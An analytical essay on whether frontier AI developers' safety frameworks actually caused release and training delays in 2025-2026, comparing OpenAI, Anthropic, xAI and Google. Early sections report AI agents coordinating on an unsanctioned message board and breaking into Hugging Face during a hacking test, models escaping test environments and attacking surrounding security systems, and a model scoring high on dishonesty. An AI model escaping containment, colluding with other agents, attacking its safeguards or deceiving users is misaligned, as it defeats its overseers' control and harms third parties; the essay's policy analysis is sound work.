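In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks, all with safeguards deliberately lowered.

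Astra, a model still in development, took no part in the break-in. After several days of tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

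The next day OpenAI announced that it was pausing all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Of the cases here, this one comes closest to a written rule stopping work, because OpenAI named the threshold, dated the finding and acted within a day.

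OpenAI was already slowing down because of the break-in, which makes it harder to credit the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, attributes a set of measures jointly to the break-in and the Astra finding. For some of these measures, the date and scope make it possible to separate the two causes.

| Measure | Timing | Likely trigger |
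|---|---|---|
| Pause on research runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | Immediately after the break-in | Break-in |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models | Began by about August 4 | Break-in |
| Monitoring of tool-using training and tests for GPT-5.6 Sol and stronger models | In place by August 18 | Mainly the break-in |
| Pause on Astra work that fell short of the new controls | August 7 | Framework, with the break-in in the background |
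| Monitoring of all other uses of Astra with tools | August 7 | Framework |
| Hold on the largest reinforcement learning run | Ended August 28 | Unclear, probably both |

On August 18 OpenAI described the two-week pause as over, so it must have begun at least two weeks earlier, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. In September OpenAI also dated the pause to the aftermath of the break-in. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) likewise tied the slowdown to a model that had escaped its test environment. Staff may have suspected when the pause began that Astra was close to the threshold, but the pause covered the company's latest models in general, and no earlier model had been rated above High.

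The new monitoring used a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimated at roughly 20% of the amount used to run the monitored models. Detectors read a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

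The framework can account for only a small part of that cost. The monitoring applies to every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, but the framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. The Astra finding only extended the monitoring to the model's remaining uses with tools. OpenAI acknowledged that it needed to go beyond its framework, which it was already rewriting.

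OpenAI restarted the largest training run on August 28, 21 days after announcing the finding, so the framework can account for at most 21 days of delay. If there was a 70% chance that the break-in alone would have kept the run on hold until the same date, the framework's expected contribution is at most 0.3 × 21, or about six days. The 70% is invented, and a reader who thinks OpenAI would have resumed quickly after the break-in would use a lower probability.

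The pause of August 7 raises a different problem, because either cause might have been enough to produce it. Let Y(F, B) be 1 if OpenAI pauses the work and 0 if it does not, where F is 1 if it has a framework and B is 1 if the break-in has happened. If each cause is sufficient and nothing else is, then:

Y(1, 1) = Y(1, 0) = Y(0, 1) = 1, and Y(0, 0) = 0

With the break-in, which did happen, the framework's effect is Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) = 0. Without it, the effect would have been Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) = 1. So a framework can make no difference in the one episode we observe and still be able to delay or restrict releases in other circumstances. Someone deciding whether companies should have frameworks ought to care more about the second figure, because most dangerous models will not arrive a few weeks after a public scandal.

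The break-in may also have influenced the finding itself. Deciding that something can't be ruled out takes judgment, and staff who had just watched agents attack another company may have been readier to raise a concern. But Astra's later results suggest that OpenAI would have had to face the question anyway. In one set of tests, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. In another, it built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file.

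The break-in certainly influenced the safeguards. OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attempted this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour partly to long-running research, so the August delay probably accounts for only some of the improvement.

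Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so its actions are a rough guide to what OpenAI might have done without one. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had built a similar tool, which blocks a model's attempts to escape its test environment. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's policy does address misaligned models.

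On September 1 OpenAI declared that Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It planned to offer the model widely but limit its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, then extend them to more defenders. This was much like the arrangement Anthropic had made for Mythos without a rule requiring it. OpenAI released Astra that autumn. It had not published an earlier launch date, so nobody outside the company knows how late the model was.

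Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an internal model had got around security safeguards to reach the internet. On September 28 OpenAI held back an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

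The bar Jain mentioned could have come from the framework, since OpenAI requires Critical models to have safeguards against unauthorised actions. It could equally have been a separate standard for alignment. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Without knowing which standard the model failed to meet, we can't give the framework much credit for this delay.

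The framework probably caused some of the extra precautions specific to Astra in August. The two-week training pause, which received much of the attention, looks like a response to the break-in.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On November 30 Amodei announced a six-week delay, but news reports differed on what Anthropic was delaying. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a pause in the release of its latest model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) described a delay in training.

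ABC News was right that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had put it off by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the models already on sale were unaffected.

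The confusion probably arose because Amodei described two other delays in the same essay. Anthropic had recently postponed some model launches because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and improved monitoring. As Johnson quotes them, these passages concern separate decisions, and Amodei does not say how long either delay lasted.

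Amodei explained the training delay without citing the Responsible Scaling Policy. He wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He presents the company's voluntary steps as a first attempt to follow the principles he wants in legislation. One of these would block the training of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety improves to match. The delay follows the logic of a framework, but he connected it to a proposed law rather than to Anthropic's existing policy.

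Anthropic could have attributed the delay to its safety policy, since it had already told the US securities regulator that it had met the policy's AI research threshold. If meeting the threshold had forced the delay, Amodei would have had a simple explanation and good publicity for the policy. He didn't give that explanation, which suggests that the threshold did not force the delay. This is only weak evidence, because the head of a newly listed company might prefer to describe a delay as a choice.

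Anthropic may have had several other motives for pausing. It had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on November 19. METR had recently estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That pace gave Anthropic a reason to worry, but also a bigger lead, some of which it could give up by pausing. OpenAI had slowed down in September, so a pause put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than it would have in the spring. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which doesn't reveal anyone's motive, but investors evidently did not punish the company.

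One commenter on the LessWrong post wondered whether Anthropic had really paused, or had just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to spend its computing power on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would expose such a trick. The strongest evidence that the delay was real is Rojas's report that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing because it has been forced to in ways that outsiders don't see, which is a reason for caution about apparent sacrifices in general.

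On this evidence, the policy gets no credit for the training delay. It may have contributed to the postponed launches, because Anthropic's policy has done more to develop classifiers against misuse than any other safeguard. However, Amodei referred to a standard that the company believes capable models require, without saying where it came from.

### OpenAI's open-weight model

In 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. The company had planned to release it in the week of July 14. On July 11, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and that it could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the model on August 5.

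The Preparedness Framework required safeguards only if the model reached High. Open weights make that requirement harder to meet, because users can run the model without OpenAI's filters and train it further. OpenAI therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as it could by training it on biology and hacking tasks. It reported that even this version fell short of High. If it had reached High, OpenAI would have needed safeguards that work on other people's computers, unlike its usual classifiers.

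The framework probably influenced which tests OpenAI ran and what counted as passing, but it is less clear that the framework caused the three weeks of delay. Altman justified the delay by pointing out that publication is irreversible, which would worry a careful company with or without a written policy. OpenAI had held back the weights of GPT-2 for much longer in 2019, when it had no framework.

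OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Altman had already postponed the model once, in June, after what he called an unexpected and impressive research result. On the day he announced the second delay, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model that OpenAI would have wanted to match. If the extra tests were the last work left on OpenAI's schedule, the safety explanation would be more likely, but OpenAI might still have run similar tests without the framework.

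### Restraint with and without a rule

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview without a rule requiring it, so a delay that coincides with a rule doesn't by itself show that the framework caused it. Astra is the clearest case of a framework triggering a pause, but it also has the strongest confounder, because the break-in could have led to a pause without the framework.

A list of delays can miss releases that frameworks affected. Anthropic had its ASL-3 safeguards ready when it launched Claude Opus 4, so there was no delay to list, but the policy's influence there is better documented than in any of the four cases here.

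Public delays are also an unrepresentative sample. Companies announce the ones that make them look responsible, and they tend to do so when safety is already in the news, which is when causes other than the framework are strongest. A more informative case would be a model that reached a threshold when safety was getting little attention, at a company that badly wanted to keep its launch date.

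## What do shortened testing and missed obligations show?

Developers with safety frameworks have cut testing time and released models before their safety reports were ready, and at least one has released a model that failed the developer's own published limit. These episodes show that the frameworks' rules did not always constrain developers. They are weaker evidence about what developers would have done without frameworks.

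Some of the complaints concern pledges to governments rather than a company's own framework.

| Case | Rule at issue | Was it broken? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's framework: test before release | Spirit strained |
| o3, April 2025 | OpenAI's commitment to specialised misuse tests | Possibly broken |
| GPT-4.1, 2025 | White House pledge to report on more powerful models | Probably silent on this model |
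| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | White House and Seoul pledges on reporting | Spirit strained on timing, text arguably broken on outside testing |
| xAI's finished framework, May 2025 | xAI's own three-month plan | Deadline missed |
| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | xAI's limit on dishonesty | Text broken |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | Google's framework: evaluate much-improved models | Spirit strained |
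| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI's framework: safeguards at the "High" level | Disputed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic's policy: publish a risk discussion | Disputed |

### From six months to a few days

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, staff squeezed the framework's tests into a single week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. A member of the testing team said a week was enough, but that they should not work that way again. OpenAI denied cutting corners and promised more time in future.

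The same report suggests that the framework had some influence. The team spent hundreds of thousands of dollars hiring human evaluators in several cities, and rehearsed so that testing could start as soon as the model was ready. It also agreed with executives that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version. So the framework could have changed which model the public got, but the plan was designed to protect the launch date.

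The week was also only part of the testing. According to OpenAI, outside testers worked on successive versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, starting about two months before the launch and continuing for more than a month after it.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper's sources were eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested models for it, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). GPT-4 had been tested for six months. One current tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, thought the company should be getting more cautious as its models improved.

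OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* also reports a complaint that testers received checkpoints, which are versions of a model still in development. OpenAI said these were nearly identical to the final models. This practice does not show that standards slipped after 2023, because it is older than OpenAI's framework. ARC had no access to the released version of GPT-4 either.

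None of these accounts cites a rule about how long testing must last. But OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, which involve training a model further on dangerous material and bringing in outside experts. The Financial Times found that the company had run these tests only on older, less capable models. OpenAI replied that there is no standard requirement for such training and that it documents its methods openly. If the commitment covered the newer models, OpenAI broke it, and faster testing would not excuse the omission.

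### Missing and late system cards

OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that OpenAI said the model was "not a frontier model", because o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. That is a reasonable reading of the White House pledge, which covers only models more powerful than those already available.

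Google could not make the same argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it advertised as its most capable model yet. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, anyone could use the model for free from March 25, 2025, but Google published nothing about safety testing that day. Its head of product for Gemini later explained the release was "experimental". Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June. It told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

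Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, quote Google's pledges. The company had promised the White House a report on each major new model, but the quoted text sets no deadline. In Seoul, it had promised to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in its risk assessments, if they do. When asked directly, Google did not say whether British or American government testers had examined the model. In August, after 60 British lawmakers signed a letter of complaint, Google said that Britain's AI Security Institute was among its testers.

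### xAI's deadline and its limit on dishonesty

In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework and said it planned to release an updated version within three months (xAI, 2025). Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that the company had missed the May 10 deadline. The finished version is dated August 20, 102 days after that deadline. In July, xAI released Grok 4 with no safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). The draft may not have applied to Grok 4, because it covered only models not yet in development.

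The finished framework did include a clear limit. xAI (2025) would deploy a system only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. Six days later, xAI published a model card for Grok Code Fast 1. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the model's dishonesty rate was 71.9%.

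xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern because the model was meant for coding and few people would use it as a general assistant. But xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that people can use it as a general chat model, and the limit has no exception for coding. No other case here is such a clear breach.

### Disputes in 2026

In one of two cases Gallagher describes from February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when a model's performance improves materially. Google first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then that it had done additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which made it look as if Deep Think had been running on the new model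 all along. If Google did the additional evaluations before launch, it followed the wording of its framework, but outsiders could not check whether it had.

GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. Gallagher thinks this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI called the wording of its safety framework ambiguous and said those safeguards were meant only for models that can also work autonomously over long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability. Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler found the wording clear.

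The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview concerned a rule that was only weeks old. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic had to publish a discussion of how a new model changed its latest Risk Report in either of two situations:

- It publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in the report.
- It determined that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. It then had 30 days to publish.

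Anthropic published the discussion on April 7, 42 days after its staff began using Mythos. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that this was probably too late under the first condition, because some partners had already been using the model for several weeks. In its system card, Anthropic applied the rule to the April release, which was also limited to selected organisations, so the partners' earlier access seems to count too. One commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that ordinary people can use the model. On that reading, Anthropic did not yet owe a discussion under this condition in April.

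The post's claim about the second condition is more tentative. The 30 days begin when Anthropic determines that a model qualifies, and the policy set no date for that decision. Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment to be very low but higher than for previous models, and it is unclear whether such an increase is "significant".

The companies mostly argued that the rule did not apply because the model was experimental, was built for coding, or lacked some other ability that the rule required. The British lawmakers had asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public gets access, but Anthropic's policy, issued six months later, still did not define public deployment.

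### What a breach implies about the counterfactual

OpenAI spent about 180 days testing GPT-4 without a framework. Suppose it spent 7 days testing o3 with one. The framework probably didn't cause the whole 173-day drop, as a before-and-after comparison would imply, because competition and automation also increased in the meantime. If competition would have cut testing to 3 days without the framework, the framework added 4 days, but if OpenAI would have spent 7 days anyway, it added nothing.

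A broken release limit allows a firmer conclusion. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 even though the company's own limit ruled it out. xAI would very likely have released the model without the limit too, so the limit almost certainly had no effect on that decision.

The limit may still have influenced later models. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists a dishonesty rate of 47% for Grok 4 Fast, and Gallagher puts Grok 4.1 Thinking just under the limit at 49%. We would expect scores like these if xAI were adjusting its models to pass, but two models are too few to rule out chance. Grok 4 Fast's rate was 63% when it answered without reasoning, so whether it passed depended on which mode xAI counted.

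Many of the disputes arose the first time a rule mattered. GPT-4o was the first major test of OpenAI's framework, GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, and the rules applied to Grok Code Fast 1 and Mythos were new. Some of the trouble may therefore come from inexperience and poor drafting, in which case companies should do better the second time.

### Measuring testing fairly

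The number of days is a poor measure of how much testing a model gets. Twenty testers working eight hours a day for 60 days put in 9,600 hours, and 200 testers can do the same in 6 days. A fair comparison would count tester-hours and list automated tests separately, since a program can repeat a known test thousands of times without detecting a new kind of danger.

Extra testers can't fully replace time, though, because they need time to learn what a model can do and to follow up on surprises. Jikguard reports that people testing GPT-4 found some concerning abilities only after two months.

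It also matters which version of a model developers tested. A developer could report what share of its tests it repeated on the final model and how much the model had changed since the earlier tests. A small update needs less new testing. Google's first defence of Deep Think relied on this idea, but a score that more than doubles is a good reason to test again.

The best measure of a framework's effect is how often test results changed a release. OpenAI said that it initially held back some of GPT-4o's multimedia features to continue safety work. Test results may have changed that release, but a researcher would need to know whether the features were otherwise ready. Hours of testing are a weaker measure, because even long tests are of little use if nobody has time to read the results. Before the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group was warned that it would have little time to analyse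 the results.

### What companies did after criticism

Critics think competition determines how much safety work a company does. In *OpenAI #13*, Mowshowitz blames OpenAI's rushed testing on a race to be first, made worse by an overreaction to the Chinese company DeepSeek. Gallagher argues that companies that write and judge their own rules will predictably weaken them as commercial stakes rise.

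Defenders of frameworks can reply that critics noticed many of these failures only because there was a public standard. Without xAI's limit, a dishonesty rate of 71.9% would have been a poor score in a model card, and nobody could have called the release a breach. This argument is weaker for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the standard came from pledges to governments, and for OpenAI's shortened tests, which insiders made public.

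If public standards discipline companies, their behaviour should improve after criticism. The evidence on testing time suggests that it didn't. OpenAI promised more time after GPT-4o, but a year later its testers were complaining that they had only days. Within a week of the Financial Times report on these complaints, OpenAI published its second framework, with the clause that lets it adjust to rivals' releases. It had probably drafted most of that text before the report appeared, so the change was not necessarily a response.

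Companies did publish more. Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about a week after Fortune pointed out that it was missing, although Google had already said one was coming. OpenAI didn't publish a system card for GPT-4.1 but later published the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* for a specialised coding model. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI changed its policy, because it was treating the newer model as High capability in biology.

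xAI became more open but dropped its clearest commitment. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has a dated list of corrections, including one to its MASK result. But in the framework that took effect on June 30, 2026, xAI (2026) describes how it decides whether risks are acceptable without the MASK limit that Grok Code Fast 1 had failed.

Criticism seems to have increased disclosure more than testing time or limits on release. This fits with companies wanting to protect their reputations, since outsiders can see a system card but not an extra month of testing. By 2026, new laws in California and the European Union were also pushing companies to disclose more, so criticism may not explain all of the increase.

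## Were thresholds set where developers already planned to act, and do they hold when reached?

Despite the missed obligations, developers have often applied the promised safeguards when a model reached a threshold. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI had a filter on the first model it rated "High" for biology. Political scientists who study treaties have long warned against drawing strong conclusions from a good compliance record like this.

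Earlier researchers had found that states mostly keep their treaties, even when nobody is likely to punish a breach. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, asked how much those treaties required. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States comply easily with a shallow agreement because they promised what they already intended to do. Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because they give states more reason to cheat.

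Von Stein (2005) tested a similar suspicion in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* Members of the International Monetary Fund can promise not to restrict payments for imports and other everyday transactions, and those that promise do restrict them less. But once von Stein accounted for the unobserved conditions that lead states to make the promise, the promise itself did little to constrain them. It mostly separated states already inclined to keep payments open from the rest.

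A threshold's depth is the difference between the safeguards the framework calls for and those the developer would have given the same model anyway. Suppose a company reaches ten thresholds and applies the promised safeguards at nine, but had planned to apply them anyway at seven of those nine. Compliance is 90%, but the framework changed only two decisions. If the company had instead rewritten the other three thresholds to match its existing plans, compliance would be 100% and the framework would have changed nothing.

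A company can easily commit to a threshold when it already plans to adopt the safeguards, or when its models won't come near the threshold for years. A company that already planned the safeguards should comply without much trouble, but one whose threshold was distant learns how demanding the safeguards are only as its models improve, which is when it has the most reason to change the commitment.

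### Evidence that a plan came first

The best evidence that a developer set a threshold where it already planned to act would be a record of the plan dated before anyone drafted the threshold, such as a product roadmap that lists the safeguard, a budget that funds it, or a log of experiments already under way. The record would also have to show a safeguard of similar strength and timing, since a company might have planned a weak filter and ended up with a strong one. A record made between drafting and publication would be ambiguous, because staff might have been acting on the draft.

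Very little public evidence passes this test. Anthropic's rule that a second person must approve access to model weights passes, because the company was discussing it before its first policy. OpenAI's early biology filter fails because, although OpenAI ran it on models below the High threshold, it did so after publishing its first framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also tells staff to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. Work that begins before a model reaches a threshold can therefore result from the framework.

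Some evidence suggests that companies committed to more than they already planned to do. Anthropic promised strong resistance to jailbreaks before it knew how to achieve it, so it can't have been writing down a finished plan. Karnofsky says the people who designed these policies chose the required safeguards based on abstract views about what would make the risk low. He assumed that companies knew better than he did what was achievable and would object to anything that wasn't. If they had objected successfully, their thresholds would have ended up close to their existing plans, as Downs and his co-authors would predict. Karnofsky now thinks the goals at Anthropic's higher levels were nowhere near achievable, which suggests that nobody had negotiated them down to what the company already intended to do.

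However, promising those higher levels required little of Anthropic in 2023. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but intentionally left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, and recognised that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company alone. This looks more like a promise made before anyone had worked out what keeping it would require than a record of existing plans.

### Two changes in the spring of 2025

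ASL-3 was the first serious test of whether Anthropic's thresholds would hold. Eight days before activating the ASL-3 safeguards, the company narrowed the security standard. Version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on May 14, 2025, no longer required Anthropic to protect model weights against technically skilled employees who were authorised to use them.

Staff had already disagreed about whether the standard covered such insiders, and Karnofsky considers the stricter goal unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic's defenders can therefore call the change a clarification, but its date suggests that the launch of Opus 4 influenced it. If the stricter reading was correct, then without the change Anthropic would have had to delay Opus 4, release it under weaker safeguards than its policy required, or argue that the model didn't need ASL-3. By Karnofsky's account, the narrower standard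 also probably did not require the limits on outgoing traffic that Anthropic had introduced.

OpenAI had loosened its framework a month earlier, though not at the last minute, since OpenAI (2025) had reported in February that it was revising its risk thresholds and safeguards. The new version lets it lower its safeguards in response to a rival's unprotected release, but only after it rigorously confirms the release and judges that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

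A clause like this weakens a threshold most when competition is intense, which is also when a developer is most likely to need the rule. But OpenAI didn't cite the clause when it explained its decision to release Astra in September 2026. It argued that the model's safeguards were good enough in themselves. Having to announce any adjustment may deter OpenAI from using the clause, since the company would have to say publicly that it was lowering its standards because a competitor had.

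The same revision removed the "low" and "medium" risk levels. OpenAI wrote in its changelog that those levels were "not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". This admission is mildly against OpenAI's interest, because its first framework had made "medium" the highest risk at which it could release a model. A limit that staff did not use is unlikely to have changed many decisions.

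### Anthropic drops the implied pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published on February 24, 2026, went further. The old policy implied that Anthropic would stop developing and deploying models if it could not keep the risk acceptable. GovAI found that the new text removes this language and turns the more demanding safeguards, such as protecting model weights against theft by states, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still commits to at least its ASL-3 protections against biological and chemical weapons, whatever its rivals do.

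Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated AI research. In the old policy, the next threshold was a model that could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. At that point, Anthropic had promised to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy drops this threshold and keeps a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. If a model reaches the higher threshold, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets that the company can change.

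The implied pause had always been conditional. The first policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could therefore have kept the pause in its policy and used the exception when it needed to. Karnofsky opposed waiting until then, partly because he doubted that invoking the exception would alarm anyone outside the company.

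Anthropic also considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that made compliance easy, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Easier definitions would have produced the kind of shallow agreement that Downs and his co-authors describe, with perfect compliance but little effect. Anthropic instead admitted that it did not intend to meet the higher standards alone, which makes the policy's loss of depth easier to see.

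The Roadmap raises the selection problem again. Karnofsky says that for each goal, Anthropic asked who would have to be involved and whether they thought it was doable. He compares this to running five kilometres, where trying for a personal record produces a faster time than trying for a world record. He may be right about motivation, but targets chosen with the people who will do the work are also more likely to match what those people already planned. If Anthropic meets most of its Roadmap goals, that will be weak evidence that the goals changed what its teams did, unless someone also knows what the teams would have done without them.

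### Pressure to find that a model is below the line

Karnofsky objects mainly to how the old policy affected Anthropic's own judgment. In early 2026 the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability that their models would cross the next biological and research thresholds within two years. The policy implied that Anthropic would then need protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection ready in time without pausing AI development, potentially for years, or slowing it about as much.

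Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have severely damaged the company, with little benefit to the public that he could see. He describes enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track.

Suppose staff think there is a 50% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. They lose little by assuming it has if the required response is to switch on classifiers that are nearly ready, but they will probably want to be almost certain if the response is to stop work for two years. A threshold that requires a drastic response can therefore leave safeguards unchanged and make the risk assessment less candid, while the company still appears to comply.

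The public record fits this account fairly well. Anthropic and OpenAI both applied their biological safeguards as a precaution, when they were unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold and the safeguards were practical to apply. In November 2026, nine months after it dropped the implied pause, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met its AI research threshold. Under the old policy, the company would have faced the choice Karnofsky dreaded after a similar finding. But Anthropic's models had also improved a good deal in those nine months, so it might have made the same declaration under the old rules. METR's reviewers had already thought it plausible that the company's July models were past its early warning threshold, so dropping the pause did not end disagreement about whether the models had reached its thresholds.

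Karnofsky led the rewrite and had an interest in describing the old policy as harmful. Still, his account of the pressure is unflattering to Anthropic and matches the incentives in the text. His belief that the company made no unreasonable decisions is weaker, because he helped run the process and outsiders can't check the borderline ones.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI kept a rule much like the one Anthropic gave up. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI will "halt further development" if a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity, until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The company had not written that standard, so it was not yet clear how demanding the rule would be. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the level.

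OpenAI had still not published a Critical standard in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capabilities. It paused only the Astra work that did not meet its stricter security controls. A strict reader could say that, without a published standard, the framework required a complete halt. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet determined that Astra was Critical, and that another part of the framework lets development continue with sufficient safeguards.

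OpenAI made the formal designation only when it also declared Astra's safeguards sufficient. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model came out two days later, on September 3. This timing fits Karnofsky's account, because by then the designation placed little burden on OpenAI. The August announcement fits it less well, since OpenAI disclosed its doubts before the safeguards were ready and accepted some delay. However, the break-in at Hugging Face had already made delay easier to justify.

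Whether a threshold held depends on how much protection it was supposed to guarantee. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, praised the clearer structure but objected that the safeguards sections set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". When a company judges its safeguards against an unpublished standard, outsiders can see that it acted at the threshold but can't tell whether it did enough.

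OpenAI decided to change the framework while Astra was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company would rewrite it, while OpenAI promised to "evolve" the document into a broader approach covering training and deployment. OpenAI had published no new version by early December. If the new version makes August's extra monitoring permanent, pressure on the threshold will have led to a stricter rule. If it also removes the instruction to halt, the outcome will be closer to Anthropic's.

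By then, the two companies had swapped their usual roles. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing down, while Anthropic maintained that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. OpenAI had a halt rule and Anthropic did not, but that may not explain the difference. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the slowdown by a general promise to act if capabilities outpaced safety. Anthropic then delayed its own training in November, although no rule required it to.

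| Rule under strain | What keeping it would have required | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, on the stricter reading | Protecting weights from skilled insiders within weeks | Narrowed the rule eight days before activation |
| Anthropic's implied pause at higher levels | Possibly years without more capable models | Removed it before declaring that it had reached such a level |
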